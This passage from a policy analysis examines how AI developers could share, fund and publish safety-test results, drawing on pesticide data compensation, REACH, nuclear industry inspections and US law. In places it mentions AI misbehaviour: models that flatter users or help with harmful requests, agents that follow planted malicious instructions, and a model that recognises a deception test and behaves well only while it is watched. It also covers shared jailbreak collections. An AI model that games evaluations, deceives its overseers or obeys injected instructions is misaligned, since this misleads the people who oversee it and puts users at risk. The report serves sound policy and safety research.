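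Coil thinks the arbitrators were wrong. Congress wanted small manufacturers to be able to enter the market, and a rival that must pay for the time it saved loses much of the benefit of citing the data. The Justice Department had warned Congress in 1977 that established companies could use compensation to price small competitors out. On the other hand, a rival that pays only its share of the successful studies contributes nothing toward the cost of the failures. Monsanto marketed one in every 10,000 chemicals it tested, according to the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

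Even companies that agree to share only the cost can disagree about how to divide it. In a second case, FMC wanted to split the cost of additional tests equally with Tricon, while Tricon wanted to divide it by market share. The arbitrators adopted neither formula, but advised that any division by market share should use expected future sales and that the bill should include interest and inflation. The two companies then settled.

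### What went wrong in Europe

Since 2007, the European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, has required companies that manufacture or import a tonne or more of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Companies registering the same substance normally submit their main safety data jointly through a lead company. Before registering, they must share existing studies on vertebrate animals instead of repeating them, and divide the costs fairly and transparently. If they cannot agree on how to divide the costs, they pay equal shares. After twelve years, later registrants can use the study summaries for free.

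The companies found it hard to work out who would pay. Before the first deadline, they sent ECHA more than two million notices that they might register a substance, far more than officials had expected. Many of these notices never led to a registration, so lead companies had to plan expensive studies without knowing how many others would share the cost. Companies that joined later bought "letters of access" to the joint data. Smaller companies in particular complained that the prices were high and that sellers would not explain them.

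The European Commission tightened the rules in 2016. Companies must now itemise their costs, separate the price of studies from administrative charges, and charge newcomers only for information they need. They must also have a way to pay back earlier contributors when another company joins. If one company has paid 10 for a study and a second joins, the second pays 5 to the first. When a third joins, it pays 3.33, which the first two split equally. *Compensating Manufacturers Submitting Health and Safety Data to Support Product Registrations* had proposed a similar approach for the United States, in which compensation would depend on how many manufacturers followed the first.

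Companies also argue about whether their products are the same substance, since impurities can change how toxic a chemical is. Sharing the cost has not ensured good data. ECHA has found important information missing from many of the registrations it has checked. Companies that share costs have a reason to keep them low, but so would a company that registered alone.

### The four firms with payment

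In the earlier four-firm example, a test costs 10 and its result is worth 6 to each firm. Larkfield ends up 2 ahead if it keeps the result secret and 4 behind if it has to publish. Suppose each of its three rivals must pay it 2.5, a quarter of the cost, to use the result. Larkfield then spends 10, collects 7.5 and gains 6 from the result, so it ends up 3.5 ahead, as does each rival.

Payment also changes what happens when all four firms have a test they could run.

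| | Gain to each firm if all four test | If one skips: gain to each firm that tests | If one skips: gain to the firm that skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication without payment | 14 | 8 | 18 |
| Publication with equal cost shares | 14 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

With payment, a firm that drops its own test reduces its gain from 14 to 10.5, so it does better to run it.

Stauffer and PPG disputed how to divide a gain like this one. Larkfield needs about 1.33 from each rival to break even, and the result is worth up to 6 to each of them. Any price in between leaves no firm worse off than if nobody had tested. At 2.5, the four firms share the net gain equally, while at 6 Larkfield keeps all of it.

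Equal cost shares may be too low for exploratory tests. Suppose half of Larkfield's tests produce nothing that any firm can use, so no rival pays for them. Larkfield then gains 3.5 half the time and loses 10 the other half, an average loss of 3.25. To break even, it would have to charge each rival about 4.67 for a useful test, which is less than the 6 the test is worth. Larkfield could instead add the cost of failed tests to the shared bill. A complete test log would help an arbitrator check that Larkfield ran the failed tests.

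These sums assume that every firm using the result pays for it. If one of the three rivals uses it secretly, Larkfield ends up only 1 ahead. If two do, it ends up 1.5 behind and would have done better not to test.

The pesticide scheme cannot show whether payment alone makes firms test more, because a company with a new active ingredient must submit studies whether or not rivals will later pay for them. Mobay, a pesticide developer, told the Pennsylvania court that companies would stop investing in new products if competitors could rely on their data. Its complaint was about the incentive to invent a pesticide, not the incentive to run an optional safety test.

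### How an AI developer could avoid paying

Nobody appears to have proposed data compensation for AI safety tests. When people discuss paying for AI data, they usually mean paying writers and artists whose work developers use to train models.

The main difficulty is detecting when a company uses a rival's data. A pesticide company cannot secretly rely on a rival's study because it must name the study to EPA. If Larkfield published its break-in tests, a rival could read them, find the same weakness in its own model and fix it without telling anyone.

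Requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model would create a checkpoint like the one for pesticides. Neither the American states nor the EU requires such a licence. The developer would have to show the regulator that its model was safe enough and cite any evidence that came from rivals. A government could instead require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its safety case, Larkfield's rival might argue that its model poses little risk of cyberattack because it solved only four of Larkfield's 38 tasks. The rival would then have to name Larkfield as the source of the tasks and offer to pay.

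A duty to publish complete test plans and logs could also expose some unpaid use. If a rival ran Larkfield's tasks, those tasks would appear in the rival's log. Illinois's independent auditors could check for this if the legislature added it to their duties. They would find it harder to learn why an engineer had changed a safeguard.

Rivals could also rewrite the tests. An AI developer that has read 38 break-in tasks could probably write similar ones within weeks, whereas a pesticide company that refuses to pay for old studies may need years to produce new ones. Larkfield could not charge a rival much more than the cost of rewriting the test. If that cost were 1, Larkfield could collect about 3 from its three rivals, less than the 4 it needs to break even. A law could require payment for imitations too, but arbitrators would then have to decide which tasks were copies and which were ideas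 anyone might have had.

Exclusive use would suit AI less well than payment. It keeps a competing pesticide off the market for a while, but farmers can still buy the original. In AI, it could stop a developer from using the best available test to show that its own model is safe. Ten years of exclusive use would also outlast many generations of models. An AI scheme should therefore offer payment without exclusive use, and for a period closer to two years than fifteen.

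### What one lab's results reveal about another's model

EPA can rely on the original toxicity studies for a competing pesticide with the same active ingredient because the products are similar enough. AI models are less alike, so a regulator could not rely on Larkfield's score to assess a rival's model, and the rival would still have to run the tasks itself. The rival would be paying mainly for the design of the tasks, though scoring software and instructions for getting a model to perform at its best could also be valuable.

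The results themselves carry over better when two companies use the same underlying model. Some developers release their model's weights, and another company can train the model further and sell its own version. This second company is the nearest AI equivalent of PPG with its copy of butylate. But further training can weaken safeguards, so even this company would have to repeat many of the tests. A regulator might accept the original results on what the model can do and require new ones on whether users can get past the new version's safeguards.

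Data compensation for AI would work best as a charge for using another firm's test. It would give developers little reward for publishing the results of tests on their own models, although the public most needs to see those results.

### Who would gain from the payments

Large developers can afford more testing, so they would probably receive most of the money. Equal shares would be especially hard on small firms. If four firms split the cost of a test that costs 10, each owes 2.5. A small developer to which a better safeguard is worth only 1 will not pay that, and the weakness stays in its model. Sharing the cost in proportion to market share would help. Firms with 55%, 30%, 10% and 5% of the market would pay 5.5, 3, 1 and 0.5. But market shares can change quickly in AI, and a forecast of future sales, which the arbitrators in the FMC case recommended, would be easy to dispute.

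Large firms can also better afford the disputes. The arbitration between Stauffer and PPG involved months of testimony and filled 2,700 pages of transcript. Under FIFRA, the two sides split the arbitrator's fee equally, whatever their size. A published price list for test sets would spare small developers much of this expense and let them see the cost of a test set before they cited it.

If the law let anyone who designed a test claim payment, some smaller specialist evaluators could earn money each time a developer cited one of their tests. Developers that wanted to be paid would also have a reason to write tests that rivals could run easily, with clear instructions and working software.

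Charging for safety tests still discourages some firms from using them, and the public bears part of the risk when a firm doesn't use them. Pesticide law reduces this problem by letting a rival use the data before the two sides have settled the price. A levy that developers paid whether or not they used a particular test would avoid the problem, and nobody would have to prove which developers had read which data.

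## Joint testing, public funding and reciprocal duties

Larkfield can charge its rivals for a test only if it can prove they used it. Developers would not need that proof if they tested together, if a government paid for the tests, or if only firms that contributed results could read other firms' results.

### What the largest developers exchange now

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit (Meserole, 2026). The voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025 covers flaws that let people get past a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of the information, such as designing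 safety tests and repairing weaknesses. A member may not use a rival's warning to improve its product in other ways.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. According to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the agreement has also helped produce datasets for testing how models handle questions about biology and computer security. The forum reports concrete safety improvements at member firms, but outsiders cannot verify them because it has not published what the firms shared or changed.

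The published terms set no minimum contribution, so a member could read everyone else's jailbreaks and withhold its own worst ones. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage, and it advises governments not to let participation trigger a duty to report. Following this advice would probably make members more candid with each other, but it could also leave regulators unaware of a danger that six companies know about.

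### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests, which compared four OpenAI models with two of Anthropic's. An AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude acted out difficult situations with each model, and another copy of Claude graded the conversations, usually with no indication of which model it was grading. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

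OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's models on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 were somewhat too ready to flatter users.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude models resisted jailbreaks, invented facts, schemed, or kept to their developer's instructions when a user pushed against them. The models did well at keeping to instructions but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In the tests for invented facts, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but got more answers wrong.

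Both companies switched off some of the filters around their models for the tests. They exchanged results before publishing, and on 27 August released scores, descriptions and excerpts from conversations, but not full test logs. Both warned against precise comparisons, and Bowman and colleagues said the absolute scores were not meaningful because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 opening prompts.

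A company that tests a rival's model has less reason to overstate its safety than the company selling it does, although two companies that expect to test each other again might both be lenient. Each company also benefited from tests the other had designed. OpenAI valued the unfamiliar scenarios, such as those testing whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. A company in such an exchange could still cheat by withholding its best tests.

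The results came too late to affect any release. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the companies tested only models that were already public. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the findings appeared.

OpenAI and Anthropic may agree to test each other's models again. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described talks between them. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, the deal would be legally binding and give each company access to the other's commercial models, but neither could keep data from the tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, noted that the companies had not presented the deal as complete, and there is no public sign that they have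 signed it since. Depending on its wording, the ban on keeping data could prevent a tester from keeping a log, and then nobody could later check its summary. The deal would also leave out unreleased models, which was the main weakness of the 2025 tests.

### When cooperation might break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

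An agreement to swap tests would presumably fall under the rule of reason. The legal risk grows when the companies also agree on how to respond to the results. Suppose Larkfield and a rival promise each other not to release any model that solves eight break-in tasks. A court could treat this as an agreement to limit output, however sensible it is. Felstead sees considerable risk in such a contract. The companies would have a better defence if an independent auditor ran objective tests and told them when to pause, but one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work. Agreeing on a minimum price to pay for safety research would also be dangerous.

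Companies that pause because a law requires it do not break antitrust law. The same reasoning should protect companies that publish test results under a legal duty, since they have made no agreement with each other. This gives mandatory publication an advantage over a private exchange.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. Anthropic asked that year for new guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead proposes both guidance and legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. One of these, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government also owe a successful plaintiff only its actual losses instead of three times that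 amount. Guidance alone would not remove the antitrust risk, because state attorneys general and private companies can also sue.

The FTC may not be lenient. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the large developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, according to the AI Central newsletter's *Incumbent Advantage*.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies hope to launch a joint body by early 2027, without government oversight. They are modelling it on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. But almost every broker that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. The companies have not explained how the AI body would enforce its standards, so a developer that disliked an expensive test might stay out.

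The fullest account is Li Jia's (李佳) *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It reports that the planners have not decided whether the proposed AI safety body would run tests itself or only set standards for others. They do not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers at first. Some people in the industry fear that the body would become a barrier to smaller competitors, and the FTC chairman has made the same complaint.

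### Tests paid for by taxpayers

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests whether leading models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and how easily users can get past their safeguards. Taxpayers fund it, beginning with £100 million for the taskforce that preceded it. Developers voluntarily give it early access to their models. The institute publishes some of its findings and lets anyone use its testing software, Inspect, for free. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

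That counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and concentrates on national-security risks. Hatheway doubts CAISI's independence because it describes itself as the industry's main contact in government. Li reports that some of the people planning the companies' standards body worry that CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models.

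Public funding does not guarantee that test results will be published. When government institutes from several countries tested a model together, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published lessons about method instead of the model's results. An agency that depends on voluntary access also has to consider whether a developer will refuse access next time if it publishes embarrassing results. A legal right of access would remove that worry, though a developer could still provide a better-behaved version of the model than the one it sells.

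Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes that would have their own computing power, receive government and philanthropic funding, and publish both their methods and their results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers said that test results are often a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere. Having several institutes would therefore also reduce the risk that every developer relies on one official set of tests and misses the same dangers.

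### A levy on developers

A levy would make the developers pay instead. In the four-firm example, a test costs 10 and is worth 6 to each firm. If each firm pays a levy of 2.5 and an agency runs one test and publishes the results, every firm ends up 3.5 ahead. If the agency runs all four possible tests, each firm pays 10 and ends up 14 ahead, as it would if all four firms tested honestly. A firm can no longer gain by skipping its own test, because it owes the levy whether or not it reads the results.

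The levy also pays for tests that find nothing useful. If half of all tests turn out this way, each firm still pays 2.5 per test but gets an average benefit of 3, a net gain of 0.5. Under data compensation, Larkfield would have to persuade its rivals to share the cost of its unsuccessful tests, or persuade an arbitrator to make them do so.

These sums assume that the agency picks good tests. If it picks one worth only 2 to each firm, every firm loses 0.5. The public might still want that test if it checks for a danger that would mostly harm people outside the industry, but the firms would have a reason to lobby for cheaper tests or a smaller levy. They might also cut back on their own exploratory work and train their models to pass the agency's tests.

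American drug companies have paid a similar charge since 1992. Their fees help pay the FDA officials who review new drugs, and reviews became faster. Under the arrangement, the companies negotiate review deadlines with the agency. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data. Whoever pays the levy may therefore gain some influence over the agency. The drug fees are only a partial precedent, because they pay for checking trials and the companies still fund the trials themselves.

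### A duty on everyone, or a pool for contributors

Larkfield loses if it is the only firm to publish, but gains if its rivals publish too. A law that binds every firm from the same day therefore removes the disadvantage of going first, and Larkfield no longer has to trust its rivals to follow.

Under the law, a firm can still skip its own test and read the others', so it is still tempted to contribute little. The firms could instead set up a pool that only contributors may read. A firm that contributed nothing would then get nothing from the pool, rather than the 14 it would gain if all four tested and shared.

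But a firm could submit a token test. Suppose one costs 1 to run and gives the others no information. The firm that submits it gets three good tests worth 18 in total, for a net gain of 17, while the firms that contributed properly net 8 each. If all four firms submit token tests, each loses 1. Somebody has to judge whether a contribution is good enough, which is hard when a test detects no danger.

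A pool also depends on secrecy, because firms don't need to contribute if its contents are already public. A law could require every firm to publish its results but reserve the test tasks and scoring software for contributors. The public would learn how Larkfield's model did, and a rival that wanted the 38 tasks would have to offer some of its own. The results would be harder to check without the tasks, so an independent reviewer would need access to both.

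### The nuclear operators' private inspections

American nuclear operators have run a scheme of this kind since 1979, when the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island led them to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a commercial reactor joined, and its members fund it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes employees of other operators spends about two weeks inspecting each plant, and INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO also collects reports of faults and mistakes and warns other plants about them.

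The members see this information, but the public does not. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

Nuclear operators find it hard to contribute little because INPO inspects their plants. Chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare, and the industry's own insurer charges more for plants with bad grades. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought that it also relied on the federal regulator in the background. INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but achieved much more after the regulator shut the plant down in 1987 on learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the owner's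 top executives soon left.

American reactors became far more reliable after 1979. They produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002, while emergency shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor a year to fewer than one. INPO probably contributed, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, and every operator had joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. Both INPO and the commission also failed to notice serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

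The comparison with AI is weakest on competition. Most nuclear operators in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so they lost no customers by helping another plant. INPO survived the opening of some electricity markets in the 1990s, so established sharing can apparently continue after competition begins. AI developers would have to start sharing while already competing for the same customers. The Frontier Model Forum cites nuclear energy as an industry to learn from, but its published arrangements include no inspectors or grades.

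### Firms that read everything and publish nothing

A developer in another country could read every American test log without publishing its own. The European Union's AI Act reaches foreign companies that put their models on the European market, and an American law could do something similar. But fines would do little to deter a company with no office, sales or assets in the country imposing them.

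In the levy example, the firms that pay still gain if one or two of the four are abroad and pay nothing. With one abroad, the other three pay 3.33 each and end up 2.67 ahead. With two abroad, the remaining two end up only 1 ahead. With three abroad, the last firm loses 4. Each foreign firm gains 6 in every case, so domestic firms would complain about unfair competition well before the scheme stopped being worthwhile. The public may care less, because if Larkfield's log makes a foreign model safer, it is safer for everyone who encounters it.

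Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a different problem. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that users can remove such a model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot withdraw the model or make anyone install a fix. If an open-weight developer copied a better safeguard from Larkfield's log, a criminal could still remove it.

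Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported that AI agents running on one of these models were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with as agents running on leading American models. The department had an obvious interest in that finding, but other researchers could download the model and check. A public tester can therefore supply some of the results that a foreign developer withholds, though not the developer's log of its own tests.

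International promises have so far been weaker. Six governments, including France and Canada, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026, together with several developers. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten company signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The announcement included no timetable or penalties. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed.

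### Which schemes pay for tests, and which show the results

| Scheme | Who pays | Does it fund new tests? | Does the public see the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | A little; it mostly spreads what members already know | No |
| Companies test each other | Each company pays for its own tests | Yes, while both keep taking part | What the companies choose to publish |
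| Government testing | Taxpayers | Yes | What the agency chooses, or is allowed, to publish |
| Levy | Developers | Yes | Only if the law requires it |
| Duty on every firm to publish | Each firm pays for its own tests | No | Yes |
| Pool for contributors | Contributors | Yes, if someone checks their quality | No |

A levy would pay for tests that no single firm wants to fund, and a universal duty to publish would make public the results of both those tests and firms' own. New York already has parts of both, since large developers will fund its new office and the office may consider further publication requirements. The state would probably need to amend its law before the office could spend the developers' money on testing their models.

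## What may be kept back: trade secrets and dangerous details

A law that made developers publish their test logs would need rules on redaction, the removal of protected details before publication. Larkfield would want to redact a lot. The records of its 420 runs contain the break-in tasks it designed and the instructions that got the most out of its model, which rivals would value. Wherever the model succeeded, the records also contain a working method of breaking into a network, which would be valuable to criminals.

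Developers can object to publishing safety testing logs on commercial, constitutional and safety grounds. These objections apply to different parts of a log, so a good reason to withhold one part rarely justifies withholding the whole log.

### What counts as a trade secret

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that almost any information qualifies as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy gives it commercial value. A trade secret can be a research idea, knowledge of what does not work, or the fact that a company has achieved some capability. Larkfield could claim its abandoned third round as a trade secret, because a rival that read the record would know which instructions to the model were not worth trying.

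The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact whatever is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. The New York State Senate's final text and the Illinois General Assembly's bill, as the Illinois Senate passed it, have almost the same wording, and all three let the developer decide what is necessary.

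Hattingh, writing about bills then pending in those three states and Michigan, saw two dangers. First, a valid trade secret might be what the public needs to know. If a developer invented a fast new safety test that any rival could copy once it knew the basic idea, the developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and nobody outside the company could judge the result. Second, a weak claim might succeed because nobody contests it. Courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only after somebody sues, and until then a company can redact material that is merely embarrassing.

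He proposed a public-interest exception. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. This would probably force Larkfield to disclose its time limits and that it dropped two tasks, since the score means little without that information. Larkfield could probably keep the exact wording of its instructions to the model secret.

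Hattingh also proposed a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer could then defend them, or suggest another way to tell the public what it needed to know, before publishing a revised version. American rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

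The states' redaction clauses contain neither remedy, and New York has weakened its clause. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to give the state's homeland security division and attorney general access to unredacted copies. The March 2026 amendment replaced this with California's approach, which only requires developers to keep the unredacted material. An attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

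Illinois comes closer to what Hattingh wanted. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that auditors there will see the unredacted versions. They must check compliance with the section of the Act that contains the redaction clause, so they should report unnecessary redactions. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to argue about trade secrets. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the industry group TechNet objected to the audits because private parties would be making "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety. In the version the Illinois Senate passed, developers may also redact the audit report before sending it to the state, so officials may not see the evidence behind an auditor's criticism.

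The redaction clauses have probably mattered little so far, because a developer that writes its own summary can leave out a secret without redacting anything. They would matter more if developers had to publish their logs, because every run that Larkfield removed would leave a visible gap that the company would have to justify.

### Monsanto's data and the Fifth Amendment

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that safety data can be such property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. In 1978, Congress overhauled the pesticide payment scheme and let EPA publish most such data, and Monsanto sued.

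The Court agreed that a trade secret is property, because its value lies in keeping it from competitors and publication destroys that value. Whether publication amounted to a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Because the rules had changed twice, the answer varied with the date of submission.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then said about secrecy | Would publication be a taking? |
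|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise to keep safety data secret | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA could not publish trade secrets | Yes, if the data were trade secrets and Monsanto did not get adequate payment |
| After 30 September 1978 | EPA could publish most health and safety data | No |

Between 1972 and 1978, companies submitted data under an explicit promise that publishing it later would break. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and still submitted data in exchange for permission to sell its products. It objected that the government was making it surrender its property to get that permission. The Court replied that the government may restrict the sale of pesticides, and that a company that accepts reasonable conditions for a registration has not had its property taken.

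The ruling on the oldest data was less obvious. A criminal statute already forbade federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but the Court did not regard this as a promise to the companies. It thought a company in a heavily regulated industry that worried the public should have foreseen that the government might one day publish the data.

Even where there was a taking, the Court left the law in place. It held that the lower court had been wrong to block the law, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. Hattingh incorrectly describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

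Other courts have sometimes protected secrets that no government had promised to keep. Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them if this could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled that publication would be an unconstitutional taking. Hattingh explains that the companies expected secrecy because legal tradition had long let them keep their ingredients secret.

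A law on AI test logs would be safest if it covered only tests that developers ran after it took effect. If it also demanded logs from 2026, it would cover tests that developers ran while state law let them redact trade secrets. Hattingh fears that the longer these redaction clauses stand, the more reasonable it becomes for developers to expect permanent secrecy. But the clauses are weaker than the promise of 1972, since they only cover what a developer may leave out of certain published documents. New York's law also allows its new office to consider further publication requirements, so developers there have some warning that the rules could change.

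The ruling on Monsanto's later data depended on the company having given up secrecy in exchange for a registration. Hattingh suggests that a state could offer AI developers a comparable benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model there. A state might try to make publishing the log a condition of filing.

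Developers could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) against that. The Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. It distinguished the Monsanto case partly because pesticides are dangerous, whereas raisins are a healthy snack. A model that can break into computer networks is presumably closer to a pesticide in this respect, which would weaken the developers' argument.

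### Can a state make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually accept laws that make a business publish plain facts about its product, but they are much stricter about laws that make it express opinions on controversial subjects.

X Corp., the owner of the social network X, relied on this distinction when it challenged a 2022 California law. The law made large platforms report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit found these requirements probably unconstitutional, because a company cannot define hate speech without taking a position on a contested question. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce them.

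The AI developer xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. He accepted that details of training data could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. He also thought the law required facts, not ideological statements. The ruling was preliminary, so it did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

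On these precedents, a state could probably make Larkfield publish that its model solved nine tasks in the first round and six in the second. It would have more trouble making the company say whether the model was "dangerous", since experts may disagree about that. Hattingh thinks a law can avoid the problem by requiring only factual commercial information reasonably related to safety. A log arguably fits that description better than a results summary, which mixes facts with the developer's judgments about catastrophic risk. But a log would strengthen Larkfield's trade-secret claim, because the company could point to particular secrets in it, which xAI failed to do with its summary.

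### Results that help attackers

An attacker could also learn from a detailed log what the model had worked out. *BountyBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 5% of the tasks when it had to find a flaw for itself, but on 67.5% when it was given a description of the flaw to exploit. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the unaided figure would probably be higher now, but the gap suggests that a good description can save a lot of work.

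Descriptions of flaws help defenders too. The best agent in the same study repaired 90% of the flaws described to it, which is a reason to tell the software's owner before everyone else. Biological results are harder to publish safely. A software company can fix a flaw before the details are published, but there is often no fix that would stop people from using a published method of making a virus more dangerous.

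Testers can report a biological danger without explaining how to cause it. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The researchers published these scores but not the full set of questions. An attacker could learn from the scores which model to try, but not how to do the laboratory work.

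The state laws already let developers redact details to protect public safety, and Hattingh's exception for the public interest would not change that. A company that lost an argument over trade secrets could therefore claim that the same passage was dangerous. A procedure for contesting redactions would have to cover both kinds of claim. The officials who ran it would need enough expertise to tell dangerous details from merely embarrassing results.

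### Tests that stop working once they are public

Developers train models on text from across the internet, so published test tasks and their solutions can become training material. A model may then reproduce an answer from its training data instead of solving the task.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for signs of this in a popular programming test built from real bug reports in public software projects. The researchers gave models a bug report without the project's files and asked which file contained the bug. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time for projects in the test, but no more than 53% of the time for projects outside it. They had probably memorised some of the material. Part of the gap could also arise because the test's projects are well known, so the models may have seen more of their code.

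Transcripts from safety tests can also get into training data. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic reported that early versions of the model sometimes repeated details from a fictional scenario in one of its safety experiments. Some of the experiment's public transcripts had ended up in the training data.

Tests of behaviour need more protection than tests of skill. If Larkfield's next model has read solutions to the break-in tasks, it will solve more of them and may look more capable than it is. Larkfield might then delay a release unnecessarily, but that mistake would not endanger the public. If a model has read a test of whether it deceives its operators, it may recognise the scenario and behave well only during the test, which would make it look safer than it is.

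Testers often put a unique string of characters in their documents so that developers can filter those documents out of training data. This fails if a developer does not filter, or if somebody copies the text without the string. Holding some tasks back is more reliable. Suppose Larkfield published 19 of its 38 sound tasks, chosen at random, and gave the other 19 to an auditor. If a later model solved 12 of the published tasks and only 4 of the hidden ones, readers would have good reason to distrust the higher score.

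### What outsiders and rivals would lose

A law could protect secrets and dangerous details in several ways, and most of them would work in combination.

| Design | Cost to outsiders who want to check the work | Cost to rivals who want to learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers of access | Most people see only totals | They see little if the law excludes competitors |
| Delayed release | They cannot check the details before the model is in use | Warnings of shared flaws arrive late |
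| Plans and outcomes without test items | They cannot judge whether the tasks were sound | They must write their own tasks |
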